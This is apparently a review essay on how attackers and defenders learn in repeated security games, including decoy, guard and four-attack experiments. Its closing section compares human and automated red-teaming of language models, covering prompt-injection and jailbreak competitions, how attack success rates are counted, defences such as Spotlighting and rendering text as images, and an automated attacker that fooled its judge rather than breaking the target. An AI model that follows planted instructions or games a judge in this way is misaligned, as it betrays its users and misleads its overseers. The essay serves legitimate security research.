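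Instance-based learning assumes that people store each attempt with its outcome, and recall recent and frequent outcomes more easily. An outcome that is *t* rounds old gets a weight of t^(−d), where *d* is the rate of decay. At node 4, a win earned 15 points and a loss took away 5. Suppose an attacker won there three and five rounds ago but hit a decoy in the last round, and *d* is 0.5. The two wins have a combined weight of 0.577 + 0.447 = 1.024 and the loss has a weight of 1, so wins get 50.6% of the total. The attacker values the node at 0.506 × 15 − 0.494 × 5, or about 5.1 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain average of the three results. The full model adds random noise and an adjustment for how similar the nodes are.

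Thompson sampling counts wins and losses at each node, weighting old and recent ones equally. From these counts it draws a random estimate of the chance that each node is real, much as in Shachat and Swarthout's model, and attacks the node with the highest value under those estimates. The estimates vary widely for nodes with few attempts, so the model keeps trying those nodes. Neither model represents the defender as having a budget and a plan.

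The simplest of the other three models is win-stay, lose-shift. The second, ε-greedy, picks a node at random in 20% of rounds and otherwise attacks the one with the best average so far. The third starts by choosing at random and gradually stops doing so. For each defender, the table shows how much each model's share of best choices per round typically differs from the human attackers' share, where 0 is a perfect match.

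| Model | Fixed decoys | Random mix | Adaptive defender | Average score against the adaptive defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based learning | 0.057 | 0.152 | 0.127 | 199 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.137 | 332 |
| ε-greedy | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.153 | 304 |
| ε-greedy, decreasing | 0.239 | 0.159 | 0.205 | 265 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.254 | 0.285 | 0.190 | 292 |
| Human attackers | | | | 173 |

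Instance-based learning came closest to the human score against two of the three defenders, and by a wide margin against the adaptive one. It had an advantage because Gutierrez and colleagues fitted it to these same attackers, separately for each defender. The fitted decay was 0.1 for the adaptive defender and 1.2 for the fixed one. At 0.1, an event from ten rounds ago has 79% of the weight of one from the last round, and at 1.2 it has 6%. People's memories are unlikely to differ that much between groups doing nearly the same task, so the decay rate probably reflects something besides memory. Thompson sampling, which was not fitted this way, matched people best against the random mix but scored almost twice as much as they did against the adaptive defender.

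Win-stay, lose-shift allows no exceptions, so its errors show roughly how often people departed from it. People left a node after nearly half of their successes against the adaptive defender and after about a quarter against the random mix. After hitting a decoy, they stayed about a third of the time against the adaptive defender and four times in ten against the random mix. They were evidently using more than the last result, but they may not have been thinking about the defender, because models that use only past outcomes matched these switching rates much more closely than win-stay, lose-shift did.

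### People who return to what has just worked

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) found a stronger response to the last result, but its participants were defenders, not attackers. In the experiment, 80 online workers from software and IT services protected a simulated cloud network. In each of 40 rounds, the worker chose one of six nodes to defend while a program that learned from its own rewards chose one to attack. Half the workers also saw forecasts, based partly on the program's current behaviour, of how the attack might move through the network.

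| Version | Same node again after a success | Same node again after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| With forecasts | 36% | 13% |
| Without forecasts | 27% | 8% |

A worker picking nodes at random would return to the same one 17% of the time. Automated defenders showed no comparable difference between success and failure. Forecasts did not remove the habit or reliably improve protection.

Aref and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than equal gains, but acknowledge that a win-stay, lose-shift habit would produce the same pattern. It could also arise if workers expected the program to attack the same node again. Workers saw which node it had attacked, so to defend the node they expected it to attack next, they would stay after a success and move to the node it had just attacked after a failure. The published rates show that workers left after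 a failure, but not where they went.

Stable preferences may also account for part of the difference. A worker who favours a node that the program often attacks will often succeed there and often return, whatever the last result was. The program also chose at random about two thirds of the time in the first ten rounds, so an early success was little help in predicting its next move.

These rates do not apply directly to attackers. The people in the decoy experiment were much more willing than these defenders to stay after a loss, perhaps because a good node was still good even if it had a decoy. The park players, who were attackers, behaved more like the defenders.

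### Whether people predict machines differently

Many defenders are now programs, and attackers may know it. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested what people expect from language models. They had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average won £3. Someone who expects an average of 50 should choose about 33, someone who expects others to reason that way should choose about 22, and in equilibrium everyone chooses 0.

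The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 was 4% against other students and 15% against the language models. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and the other five mentioned cooperation.

The prediction was wrong, since both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, chose 50. The mistake did no harm because any number below 50 beat them. An attacker who predicts a defender badly can be lucky in the same way.

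The students always played other people first, so they may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought about the game for longer. In one session, the matching game against people was the first game they played. Without that session, the average drops by 4 points, which is no longer significant, and the rise in zeros, from 6% to 17%, is only suggestive. Both models are several generations old, and people who have used newer ones may expect something different.

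Chen, Fong and Lin (2024), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, told participants that their computer opponents were fully rational, so that they did not have to guess how well their opponents would reason. Participants then reasoned through more steps than when they faced choices that other people had made, and about 38% showed the same depth of reasoning in two very different games. People who reason only one or two steps ahead against other people may therefore be capable of more, and may stop there because they think their opponents will too.

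An attacker who expects a program to defend perfectly might therefore think harder, or might see no point in looking for a weakness. Neither experiment tests this, because in both games a player facing a better opponent still has one best choice, whereas an equilibrium defence makes several targets equally good.

Some evidence comes from repeated play. Griessinger and colleagues reran their game with 76 people in Trento, who knew they were playing against adaptive algorithms. In the favoured role, those who predicted their opponent at all seemed to do so in a more sophisticated way than the people in Lyon who had played against other people. But the two groups came from different countries, and people earned no more against the algorithms.

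### Telling prediction from repetition

Repeated attacks on the same weak target are poor evidence for either belief learning or reinforcement learning, because both produce them. A better test is to change what attackers know without changing their rewards. If an experimenter shows attackers where the guard was on days when they struck elsewhere, a belief learner will use the information and a reinforcement learner will not. This comparison was not possible in the decoy experiment because attackers did not see the nodes they had not attacked. Griessinger and colleagues could not make it either because they gave everyone full information, so their evidence for prediction comes from how well the models fitted.

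First attempts can also distinguish prediction from repeating rewarded choices, since there are no past rewards to repeat. The difference between hiders and seekers is one sign of prediction. In the gate games, players also responded to displayed changes in cover without having tried the new defence, but this shows only that people can act on a forecast that someone else has made for them.

With three or more targets, an attacker's move after a loss helps show whether they are learning from past rewards or predicting the defender. Suppose the guard follows a fixed route from A to B to C, and the attacker has just met the guard at A. A reinforcement learner values A less and goes to whichever of B and C has given higher rewards in the past. A belief learner who has noticed the route expects the guard at B next and goes to C, even if B has usually given higher rewards. People do poorly on this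 test when the pattern is complicated, as the rock-paper-scissors students did against the more complex bots.

People's choices often don't match their stated predictions, which limits what we can learn by asking attackers what they expect. When Barak and Costa-Gomes gave students the numbers that eight opponents had chosen, 82% found the best reply, but when students had to predict their opponent in a two-player version, only 24% chose a number plausibly consistent with their own prediction. The two-player game is unusual in that the lower number always wins, and many students may have missed this.

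## What happens when the defender adapts to the attacker

Most of the weak defences discussed so far did not adapt to the attacker. The matching-pennies programs chose their moves in fixed proportions, and the fixed decoys never moved. In the decoy experiment, people scored much less against the adaptive defender than against the fixed one. Their lower scores could mean that people struggle to exploit a defender who adapts, or only that such a defender leaves them less to exploit.

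### A game with four attacks

*Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* (Veksler, Buchler and colleagues, 2020) tested people against computer defenders designed to predict their attacks. The person chose one of four attacks and the computer chose one of four defences. The table gives the chance that the attack succeeded.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 15% | 45% | 50% | 90% |
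| Defence 2 | 55% | 10% | 90% | 45% |
| Defence 3 | 50% | 90% | 15% | 45% |
| Defence 4 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

A defender who always uses defence 1 loses 90% of the time to an attacker who finds attack 4. Each of the other defences also has one attack that beats it 90% of the time. In equilibrium, the defender mixes the four defences with probabilities of 27.5%, 24%, 27.5% and 21%, and every attack then succeeds half the time. A fixed defence is therefore exploitable by 40 percentage points.

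An attacker who picks at random also wins half the time, whatever the defender does, because the four success rates in each row add up to 200%. A random attacker's exploitation share is therefore always zero in this game, whereas in the two-target game random choices could exploit a weak defence by accident.

### How a program can predict an attacker

The game came from an earlier study with simulated attackers. Veksler and Buchler (2016), in *Know Your Enemy*, proposed that a defender should keep a running model of each attacker, using a technique called model tracing:

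1. The program starts with a value of zero for each attack.
2. After each round, it notes which attack the person actually chose and updates that attack's value with the reinforcement formula from the previous section, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. It does this even if it had predicted a different attack.
3. It predicts that the person will next choose the attack with the highest value, and uses the defence that best stops it.

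Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and the attacker has won twice with attack 4 and lost once with attack 1. Attack 4 has a value of 0.36 and attack 1 a value of −0.2, so the program uses defence 4, which cuts attack 4's chance of success to 10%. If attack 4 then fails twice, its value drops to −0.13. Attacks 2 and 3, which the attacker has not tried, are still at zero, so the program predicts the attacker will switch to one of them.

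People learn at different speeds, so Veksler and Buchler added parameter fitting. The program runs several copies of the model with different learning rates, checks which copy would have predicted the most past choices, and uses that copy's predictions. The copies can make different predictions from the same history. Suppose attack 4 has won three times and then lost, and attack 3 has won once. A copy with a learning rate of 0.1 assigns attack 4 a value of 0.14 and attack 3 a value of 0.10, so it predicts attack 4. With a rate of 0.4, the values are 0.07 and 0.40, so the copy predicts attack 3.

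Over 200 simulated rounds, the equilibrium defence stopped 100 attacks. Model tracing stopped between 122 and 154, depending on how much random noise the attacker's choices contained. Attackers who learned faster were generally easier to stop, because their next choice depended more on their recent results. When the defender assumed the wrong learning rate, it stopped up to 23 fewer attacks, but with parameter fitting it came within one attack of the number it stopped using the best rate.

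The program had more trouble when the simulated attacker began with a strong dislike of one attack. The attacker never tried that attack, so the program kept its value at zero. Veksler and Buchler solved this by lowering the value of every unused attack slightly each round.

These results favoured the method because the simulated attackers learned by the same formula the program used to predict them. None of them considered what the defender was doing.

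### Human attackers against the predictive defenders

Veksler and colleagues recruited 40 people through Mechanical Turk for each of four defenders. One defender always used the same defence, one used the equilibrium mix, one used model tracing, and one used model tracing with parameter fitting. Each person attacked for 50 rounds. Some read a story about stealing data from a network, and chose whether to concentrate on the main server and whether to scan for weaknesses continuously. Others read about planting roadside bombs, but the choice of story made no significant difference.

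The instructions did not give the success rates, and after each round people learned only whether they had won. Each win paid 5 cents. Over 50 rounds, the best attack against a fixed defence would earn about $2.25 in bonuses, while choosing at random would earn about $1.25.

A defender guessing at random would choose the best reply to the person's attack 25% of the time. The fixed defender did so significantly less often, and the equilibrium mix did not differ from chance. Model tracing beat chance by about 7 percentage points, and model tracing with parameter fitting beat it by about 5.

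People adapted to the fixed defender. It always uses defence 1, which is the best reply only to attack 1, so a best-reply rate below 25% means that attackers learned to avoid the attack most likely to fail. But they may not have found the best attack. An attacker who settled on attack 2 would win only 45% of the time, less than in equilibrium, while one who chose evenly among attacks 2, 3 and 4 would win 62% of the time, for an exploitation share of 29%.

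Veksler and colleagues do not report how often attackers won, but we can estimate it roughly from the payoff table. On average, an attack succeeds 12.5% of the time against the best reply and 62.5% of the time against the other three. If the wrong replies were evenly spread, choosing the best reply 7 percentage points more often would cut attackers' success from 50% to 46.5%, a reduction of fewer than two wins in 50 rounds. By the same arithmetic, the simulated defenders had found the best reply in roughly 46% to 79% of rounds, compared with 30% to 32% against people.

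Even this estimate may overstate how well the predictive defenders do, because it counts a wrong reply that lets through 45% of attacks the same as one that lets through 90%. An attacker who knew that the program expected attack 4 could switch to attack 1, which succeeds 90% of the time against defence 4.

### Hiding the ability to predict

Veksler and colleagues suspected that attackers had noticed the prediction and become harder to predict. In a second experiment, they therefore delayed prediction until the last 20 rounds. For the first 30, the program with parameter fitting used a fixed defence against one group and the equilibrium mix against another. The table shows how many of the 40 attackers the program predicted at each rate over the last 20 rounds. The bottom row shows the numbers calculated for chance alone.

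| Defender in the first 30 rounds | Predicted 40% of the time or more | Predicted 15% to 35% | Predicted 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive from the start | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Equilibrium mix | 25 | 14 | 1 |
| Fixed defence | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Expected from random guessing | 4 | 32 | 4 |

After a fixed opening, the program correctly predicted 40% to 70% of each attacker's choices for 32 of the 40 attackers. In the last 20 rounds, it chose the best reply more often than the program that predicted from the start, and slightly more often than it did after an equilibrium opening.

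A defender that hides its ability to predict attacks by starting with a fixed defence can lose more rounds than it later saves. An attacker who finds the best attack at once wins about 27 of the first 30 rounds, compared with 15 against the equilibrium mix. If the program then predicts half of the last 20 attacks correctly, attackers win about 7.5 of them instead of 10. The defender therefore loses up to 12 extra rounds early on to save about 2.5 later. Veksler and colleagues recommend hiding the ability until a critical moment, which makes sense only if the later attacks matter much more. Starting with the equilibrium mix avoids those extra losses, and 25 attackers were still predictable after it.

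A third group faced the equilibrium mix for 30 rounds and then a fixed defence for 20. In the last 20 rounds, the defender's rate of best replies fell significantly below chance. People therefore began to avoid the worst attack within 20 rounds of an unannounced change.

### Whether the attackers had noticed

Veksler and colleagues conclude that people adapted once they realised the defender was predicting them. They suggest that some even guessed what the program would expect and did the opposite. Their evidence for this is that the program correctly predicted five attackers no more than 10% of the time, including one whom it never predicted in 20 rounds. But by luck alone, about four of the 40 people would be predicted that rarely. The chance of never being predicted is about 3 in 1,000 for any one person, but about 12% for at least one person in a group of 40.

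A simpler explanation is that the fixed opening trained a habit. People who found an attack that worked 90% of the time kept using it, and the program could counter it when the defence changed. An exploratory analysis fits this account, since the worse the defender did against an attacker during the fixed opening, the better it tended to do against that attacker afterwards.

A program that predicts an attacker's choices can also make the attacker less predictable without the attacker noticing. If the program keeps blocking a person's favourite attack, that attack fails more often. The four attacks then seem about equally good, and the person chooses between them on a whim. Against the equilibrium mix, a favourite attack keeps succeeding half the time, so the person loses nothing by repeating it. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*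 cites an extreme case in which macaques facing a computer that played the equilibrium mix ended up choosing the same move more than 90% of the time.

Other experiments also suggest that people can be unpredictable without knowing that they need to be. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, groups of players chose almost randomly although their opponent did not try to exploit them. In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity*, rock-paper-scissors players who were told that the computer would use their patterns against them were no more random than players who were not told.

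The best evidence for real adaptation is that each predictive program seemed better at predicting people who had faced the other one, which would make sense if people were learning to evade the program they faced. But this pattern was found after the fact, and the paper describes it only as a possible effect. It does not report asking attackers what they thought the defender was doing.

### People in the defender's role

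Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, reversed the roles by having 927 people each defend against one of three programs for 100 rounds, so the people were trying to exploit the attacker. In each round, the program either hacked the network or did nothing, and the person either watched the network or did nothing. The table gives the defender's average payoff, and the attacker's is the same number with the opposite sign.

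| | Attacker hacks | Attacker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Defender watches | 3 | −2 |
| Defender does nothing | −10 | 0 |

In equilibrium, the attacker hacks in 2 rounds out of 15, and the defender watches in two thirds of rounds and loses an average of 1.33 points per round. One program played this equilibrium strategy. Another hacked half the time, so the player's best response was always to watch. The adaptive program used fictitious play, choosing its moves based on a count of the player's past choices. Players started with 200 points, each worth 1 cent.

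| Attacker | Best expected final score | Average final score | Share of the available gain | Rounds in which people watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 67 | 67 | none available | 47% |
| Even split | 250 | 156 | 49% | 82% |
| Adaptive | 396 | 132 | 20% | 67% |

The adaptive program was the most exploitable of the three because it was predictable. It hacked whenever the defender had watched in fewer than two thirds of past rounds, and otherwise did nothing. A defender who knew this could watch only when the program was about to hack, gaining 3 points each time and losing nothing in the other rounds. The defender would watch in about two thirds of rounds and earn close to 2 points per round.

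People watched the adaptive program in 67% of rounds, the same proportion as in equilibrium. They earned about twice the equilibrium score, so some of their watching must have been well timed. In this game the adaptive program offered more to exploit than the even split, where the best response never changed, but people took a much smaller share of the available gain. The decoy scores alone could not separate skill from opportunity in this way.

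Players scored higher against the adaptive program when they knew more about the payoffs. Those who saw the average result of a watched hack, as in the table, scored 163 on average. Those who knew that such a hack had a 35% chance of success scored 124, and those who did not know the chance scored 107. This information made no significant difference against the even split. Real attackers seldom know their chances exactly, so these results suggest that they would find an adaptive opponent harder to exploit than a laboratory player with a full payoff table would.

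Moisan and Gonzalez also claim that people can easily exploit the equilibrium mix, but the payoffs in their game rule this out. The defender loses a fixed 1.33 points per round with that mix, and people finished with exactly the score this implies. The researchers recommend adaptive defences over random ones, but their results support this only when the random defence is an even split, since the equilibrium program held people to about half the score that the adaptive program did.

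The players were defending, and they saw neutral labels instead of a story about hacking. Their results show how well people exploit an adaptive opponent, but people trying to break in may behave differently.

### Learning programs that people can beat

Earlier experiments also found that people could beat opponents that adapted. Shachat and Swarthout review studies by Messick, Coricelli and Spiliopoulos in which people played against programs using versions of fictitious play. Messick's players earned substantially more than the equilibrium payoff, and even more when the program used only the last five rounds. Fictitious play tends to repeat the same choice for long stretches, which people can learn to anticipate.

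In their own experiment, Shachat and Swarthout used two learning programs that chose partly at random. The programs were more sensitive than people to departures from equilibrium, and shifted towards the best response when they detected a departure. But the shifts were too small to raise the programs' earnings significantly. A defender can therefore predict an attacker correctly and still gain almost nothing if it adjusts its strategy too little.

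How people think about the opponent may matter as much as how the opponent behaves. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, analysed 26 people who repeatedly chose between two options against programs that predicted their choices with varying sophistication. The same people beat the sophisticated programs when told they were playing hide-and-seek against other players, but lost to them when told they were choosing between two slot machines, although they received the same kind of feedback in both cases. Attackers may therefore do better if they treat a predictive defence as an opponent rather than as a machine that sometimes fails.

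### The trade-off between exploiting and being exploited

A defender can exploit an attacker's habits only by leaving equilibrium, which creates a new weakness. In the two-target game, A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, and the equilibrium defence covers A 75% of the time. If the attacker strikes A 40% of the time instead of the equilibrium 25%, the defender can lose less by covering A more often, but this leaves B more exposed.

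| Cover on A | Average loss if the habit continues | Average loss if the attacker finds the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

A defender who covers A every day gains 0.15 a day while the attacker's habit lasts and loses 0.25 a day once the attacker moves to B, so five days of gains offset three days of losses. The gamble is worth taking if the attacker is slow to notice the change or the defender is quick to return to equilibrium.

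A defender who constantly adapts can still be exploited. Suppose the defender always guards the target that was attacked last. An attacker who keeps returning to the same target finds it guarded every time after the first, but one who alternates between A and B always finds the target open and earns 2 on average, more than the 1.5 available against a fixed even split. Whether this defence is better than the fixed split therefore depends on how the attacker chooses targets.

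The defender can also lose by misjudging an attacker who never adapts. *StratFormer*, the poker program, plays closer to the best response against opponents it was trained to treat as more exploitable. Against the weakest of 12 test opponents, it won 0.82 big blinds (the standard betting unit) more per hand than equilibrium play did. But against four of the six opponents closest to equilibrium, it did up to 0.17 big blinds per hand worse than equilibrium play. None of these opponents changed strategy in response, so the losses came from the program's errors.

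Some defenders try to create habits in attackers rather than wait for them to develop. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes networks with features designed to trigger attackers' cognitive biases. Suricata, an intrusion detection program, raised more alerts on these networks. The extra alerts give defenders more chances to catch an intruder, but an attacker who recognised the features could avoid them or use them as a distraction.

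Veksler and colleagues propose that the defender should keep checking how well it predicts each attacker. It would use the equilibrium mix against attackers who seem random, its prediction against those who seem predictable, and the reverse of its prediction against those who seem to be outguessing it. Twenty rounds are too few to sort people this way, because about one random attacker in ten would look like an outguesser by luck and another one in ten would look predictable. Misclassifying random attackers does no harm, since they win half the time against any defence in this game, but a person who changes approach after the defender has classified them could exploit the response.

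## How human and automated attackers differ in red-teaming

Red-teaming, testing a system by attacking it with permission, is slow and expensive when people do it, so developers of AI systems increasingly use programs as attackers. A strong program can replace people when the aim is to learn whether any attack can break a defence, but to estimate how often people will break it, the program has to choose and fail as they do. In the decoy experiment, however, all five learning programs outscored people against the adaptive defender.

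Most of the evidence in this section comes from attacks on language models, many of which act as agents that read email, browse the web or edit files for a user. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its developer's rules. Some defences are learned classifiers that scan text for planted instructions, and others retrain the model or change how it receives the text. Researchers have no equilibrium payoff to use as a baseline, so they report attack success rates instead of exploitation shares.

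### What an attack success rate counts

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a program succeeds on 0.5% of its tries and a person on 10%. If the program makes 500 tries and the person makes ten, the program has a 92% chance of breaking the target at least once, compared with 65% for the person.

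The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt, per attacker or per target. If 100 people each make ten attempts on the same target and only one person succeeds, in five of their attempts, the success rate is 0.5% per attempt, 1% per attacker and 100% per target.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 language models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging.

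| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 8,648 successes in 271,588 (3.2%) |
| Attacks submitted for judging | 8,648 successes in 67,634 (12.8%) |
| Participants | 18.6 successes each on average |
| Models | people broke all 13 |

The gap between models also depends on whether successes are counted by attempt or by behaviour. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a ratio of 17. But they elicited 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once from Opus and all 37 from Gemini, a ratio of less than 3.

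An earlier competition had a similar outcome. According to the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, participants made more than 2 million attempts in a month and broke every agent, although only one chat in 25 succeeded. The talk also gives a total of 60,000 violations, which implies a success rate closer to one in 33.

Published success rates for attacks are not always comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% success for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. Huang and colleagues counted their method as successful on a request if the best of 392 responses was harmful, but allowed the rival only one response. With 392 independent tries, a method that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

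Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model, 50 times each without using any jailbreak method. When the model was set to respond very randomly, 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in a published comparison had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, although a different judge scored those results.

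### When the formula fails

An attacker's average success rate on single tries is not enough to predict how many targets repeated tries will break. Suppose the average is 20% across ten targets. If each try has a 20% chance of breaking any given target, 49 tries on each target will almost certainly break all ten. If two targets break on every try and the other eight never break, the same number of tries will break only two.

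Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this. When they varied how randomly Llama 2 chose its words, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The success rate for 49 tries kept rising as randomness increased, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Tries are also not independent when the attacker learns from them. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker a fixed number of queries to a defending model. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each response than when it made the same number of separate attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. The formula therefore understates what a learning attacker can do with many tries.

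Whoever decides what counts as a success can distort the rate too. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it miscounts) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which half of all attacks succeed. An automated judge is 80% accurate on each system, but it measures a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if it catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes on the first system, but catches 76% and miscounts 16% on the second. False alarms matter even more when success is rare. If the true rate is 0.5%, a judge that catches every success but counts 1% of failures as successes measures a rate of 1.5%.

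Automated attackers can make this problem worse, because they may learn to get the judge to score an attack as successful without breaking the target. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) saw one of their trained attackers do this, and they checked all the reported attacks by hand.

### When people were ahead

Nasr and colleagues recount that simple algorithms that needed little computation broke the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than any person could. Researchers expected the same methods to work on language models, but there the methods were slow and needed a lot of computation, and expert humans routinely beat them. One method needed 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce a single attack.

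The work that Nasr and colleagues cite on human attacks includes *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 paper by Nathaniel Li and colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which accompanied research from the same year, automated attackers at the time tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that didn't work.

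Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with stronger attackers, including programs that revised their attacks using feedback from the target. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the group's search program both attacked 29 of the same scenarios, each pairing a defence with a language model.

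| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | less than the search program |

Up to about 500 people attacked each scenario, and the 100% figure counts a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded. If 300 people each had a 2% chance, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time. The search program ran only once per scenario. If each run had a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, two runs would break 90% of them and three would break 97%. The actual gain would probably be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues expect extra runs to help considerably.

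The comparison with individuals is closer. The best participant led the program by about two scenarios, and the program beat two of the three people who attempted the full set. Effort was uneven here too, because people could spend longer on some scenarios than on others.

### Why submissions are a poor measure of human skill

Nasr and colleagues do not simply compare success rates per attempt, for reasons they give in an appendix. Competitions attract both experts and beginners, and some participants submit the same thing repeatedly, perhaps with a script, which lowers the average human success rate. Programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts, but each one takes much less time.

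The prizes also encouraged people to continue after a success. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length, and the shortest one in each challenge won $200. A participant who had already broken a target could keep submitting shorter versions, and each success would raise the success rate.

Participants attacked each scenario with and without its defence, in 30 pairings of a defence with a model or model setting. Their success rate per submission was higher with the defence in 17 pairings, lower in 10 and the same in 3. With one learned classifier in place, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 23.8%, compared with 9.3% without it. The classifier may have made the model easier to attack, or people may have reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version.

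These rates are difficult to compare with the search program's results. For GPT-5 Mini, for example, the two figures for human attackers are for low and medium reasoning effort.

| Defence | Search program: share of tasks broken | People: share of submissions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks off the text the model should trust | 47% | 0.4% and 0.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 69% | 0.3% and 0.2% |
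| PromptGuard, a learned classifier | 75% | 1.0% and 1.3% |

People's success rates look roughly 50 to 350 times lower than the program's, but the program's rates are based on up to 800 queries per task. With a 0.2% success rate per submission, 800 independent submissions would have an 80% chance of at least one success. The human figures also come from one task per defence, while the program attacked a whole set of tasks.

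Human and automated attackers found some of the same targets hard. The automated attacker broke more than 80% of tasks in most combinations of model and defence. The main exceptions involved GPT-5 Mini or a learned classifier called PIGuard. People succeeded in at most 2.4% of submissions against any GPT-5 model, but in up to 43.7% against other models. The automated attacker's results were therefore a reasonable guide to which models would resist people, although it failed to break some scenarios that someone in the crowd could.

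The published success rate against GPT-5 in the test of the Protect AI classifier is 0.0% at both settings, which is hard to reconcile with Nasr and colleagues' statement that competitors beat every challenge. The rate may have been rounded down to zero, or it may use a stricter definition of success. During the competition, an attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's own task, a condition that the automated attacks did not have to meet.

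### GPT-Red against human-written attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model, to attack other models. It played against a varied group of defending models that learned at the same time, so each side had to keep improving. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest documented training run for language-model safety, using about as much computation as the final training stage of OpenAI's recent models.

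OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training, taken from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

The paper describes the same comparison as an "average" attack success rate, which may be a different measure. In the original competition, the lowest share of behaviours broken for any model was 35%, for Claude Opus 4.5, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 on at least 35% of the behaviours counted for it. Unless OpenAI's copy of the test was very different, the 13% cannot be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. It is more likely an average over individual human attacks.

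If the 13% human success rate counts each attack separately, the gap partly reflects how attempts were counted, because GPT-Red could test its ideas on the defender before submitting a final attack. If each human attack independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of 13 attacks would succeed 84% of the time. Scenarios vary in difficulty, so reaching that rate might take more attacks, but a group of people could still come much closer to GPT-Red than 13% suggests. People also had less opportunity to attack GPT-5.1, which joined the competition only for its second wave and attracted fewer attempts than the other models.

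Still, the result reverses the earlier pattern for single attacks, in which people routinely won. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average without access to the defender. It did much better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better again. Since the earlier results, attackers had become able to practise on their target, and OpenAI had trained one attacker on a very large scale. GPT-Red had also trained against other models in the GPT-5 series, so it may have been unusually well prepared for this defender.

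Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not always better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. OpenAI plans to continue red-teaming with people and outside organisations alongside GPT-Red.

GPT-Red also helped train a defender, GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed human attacks from the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one apparent success was a grading error. This suggests that training against an automated attacker can protect a model from human ones. However, the people who wrote those attacks had never seen GPT-5.6. Nasr and colleagues had broken defences that looked nearly perfect against recorded attacks, so new human attacks on GPT-5.6 would be a much stronger test.

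### Experts against a defence that turns text into pictures

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple defence called Pictionary against both human and automated attackers. Pictionary converts untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Language models mostly learned to follow instructions from text, so they are less likely to obey the same words in an image, although they can still read them.

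Seven experts attacked the defence for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. They targeted four models in simulated banking tasks and could see each model's responses and the tools it used. Two automated attackers also searched for weaknesses, one by trial-and-error training and the other by proposing and refining attacks.

The table compares these attackers with seven attacks that did not adapt to the target. Zhang and colleagues pooled everything the adaptive attackers found, whether they were people or programs.

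| Model | How it received untrusted text | Fixed attacks succeeded | Adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | as text | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | as an image | 7.7% | 31.0% |
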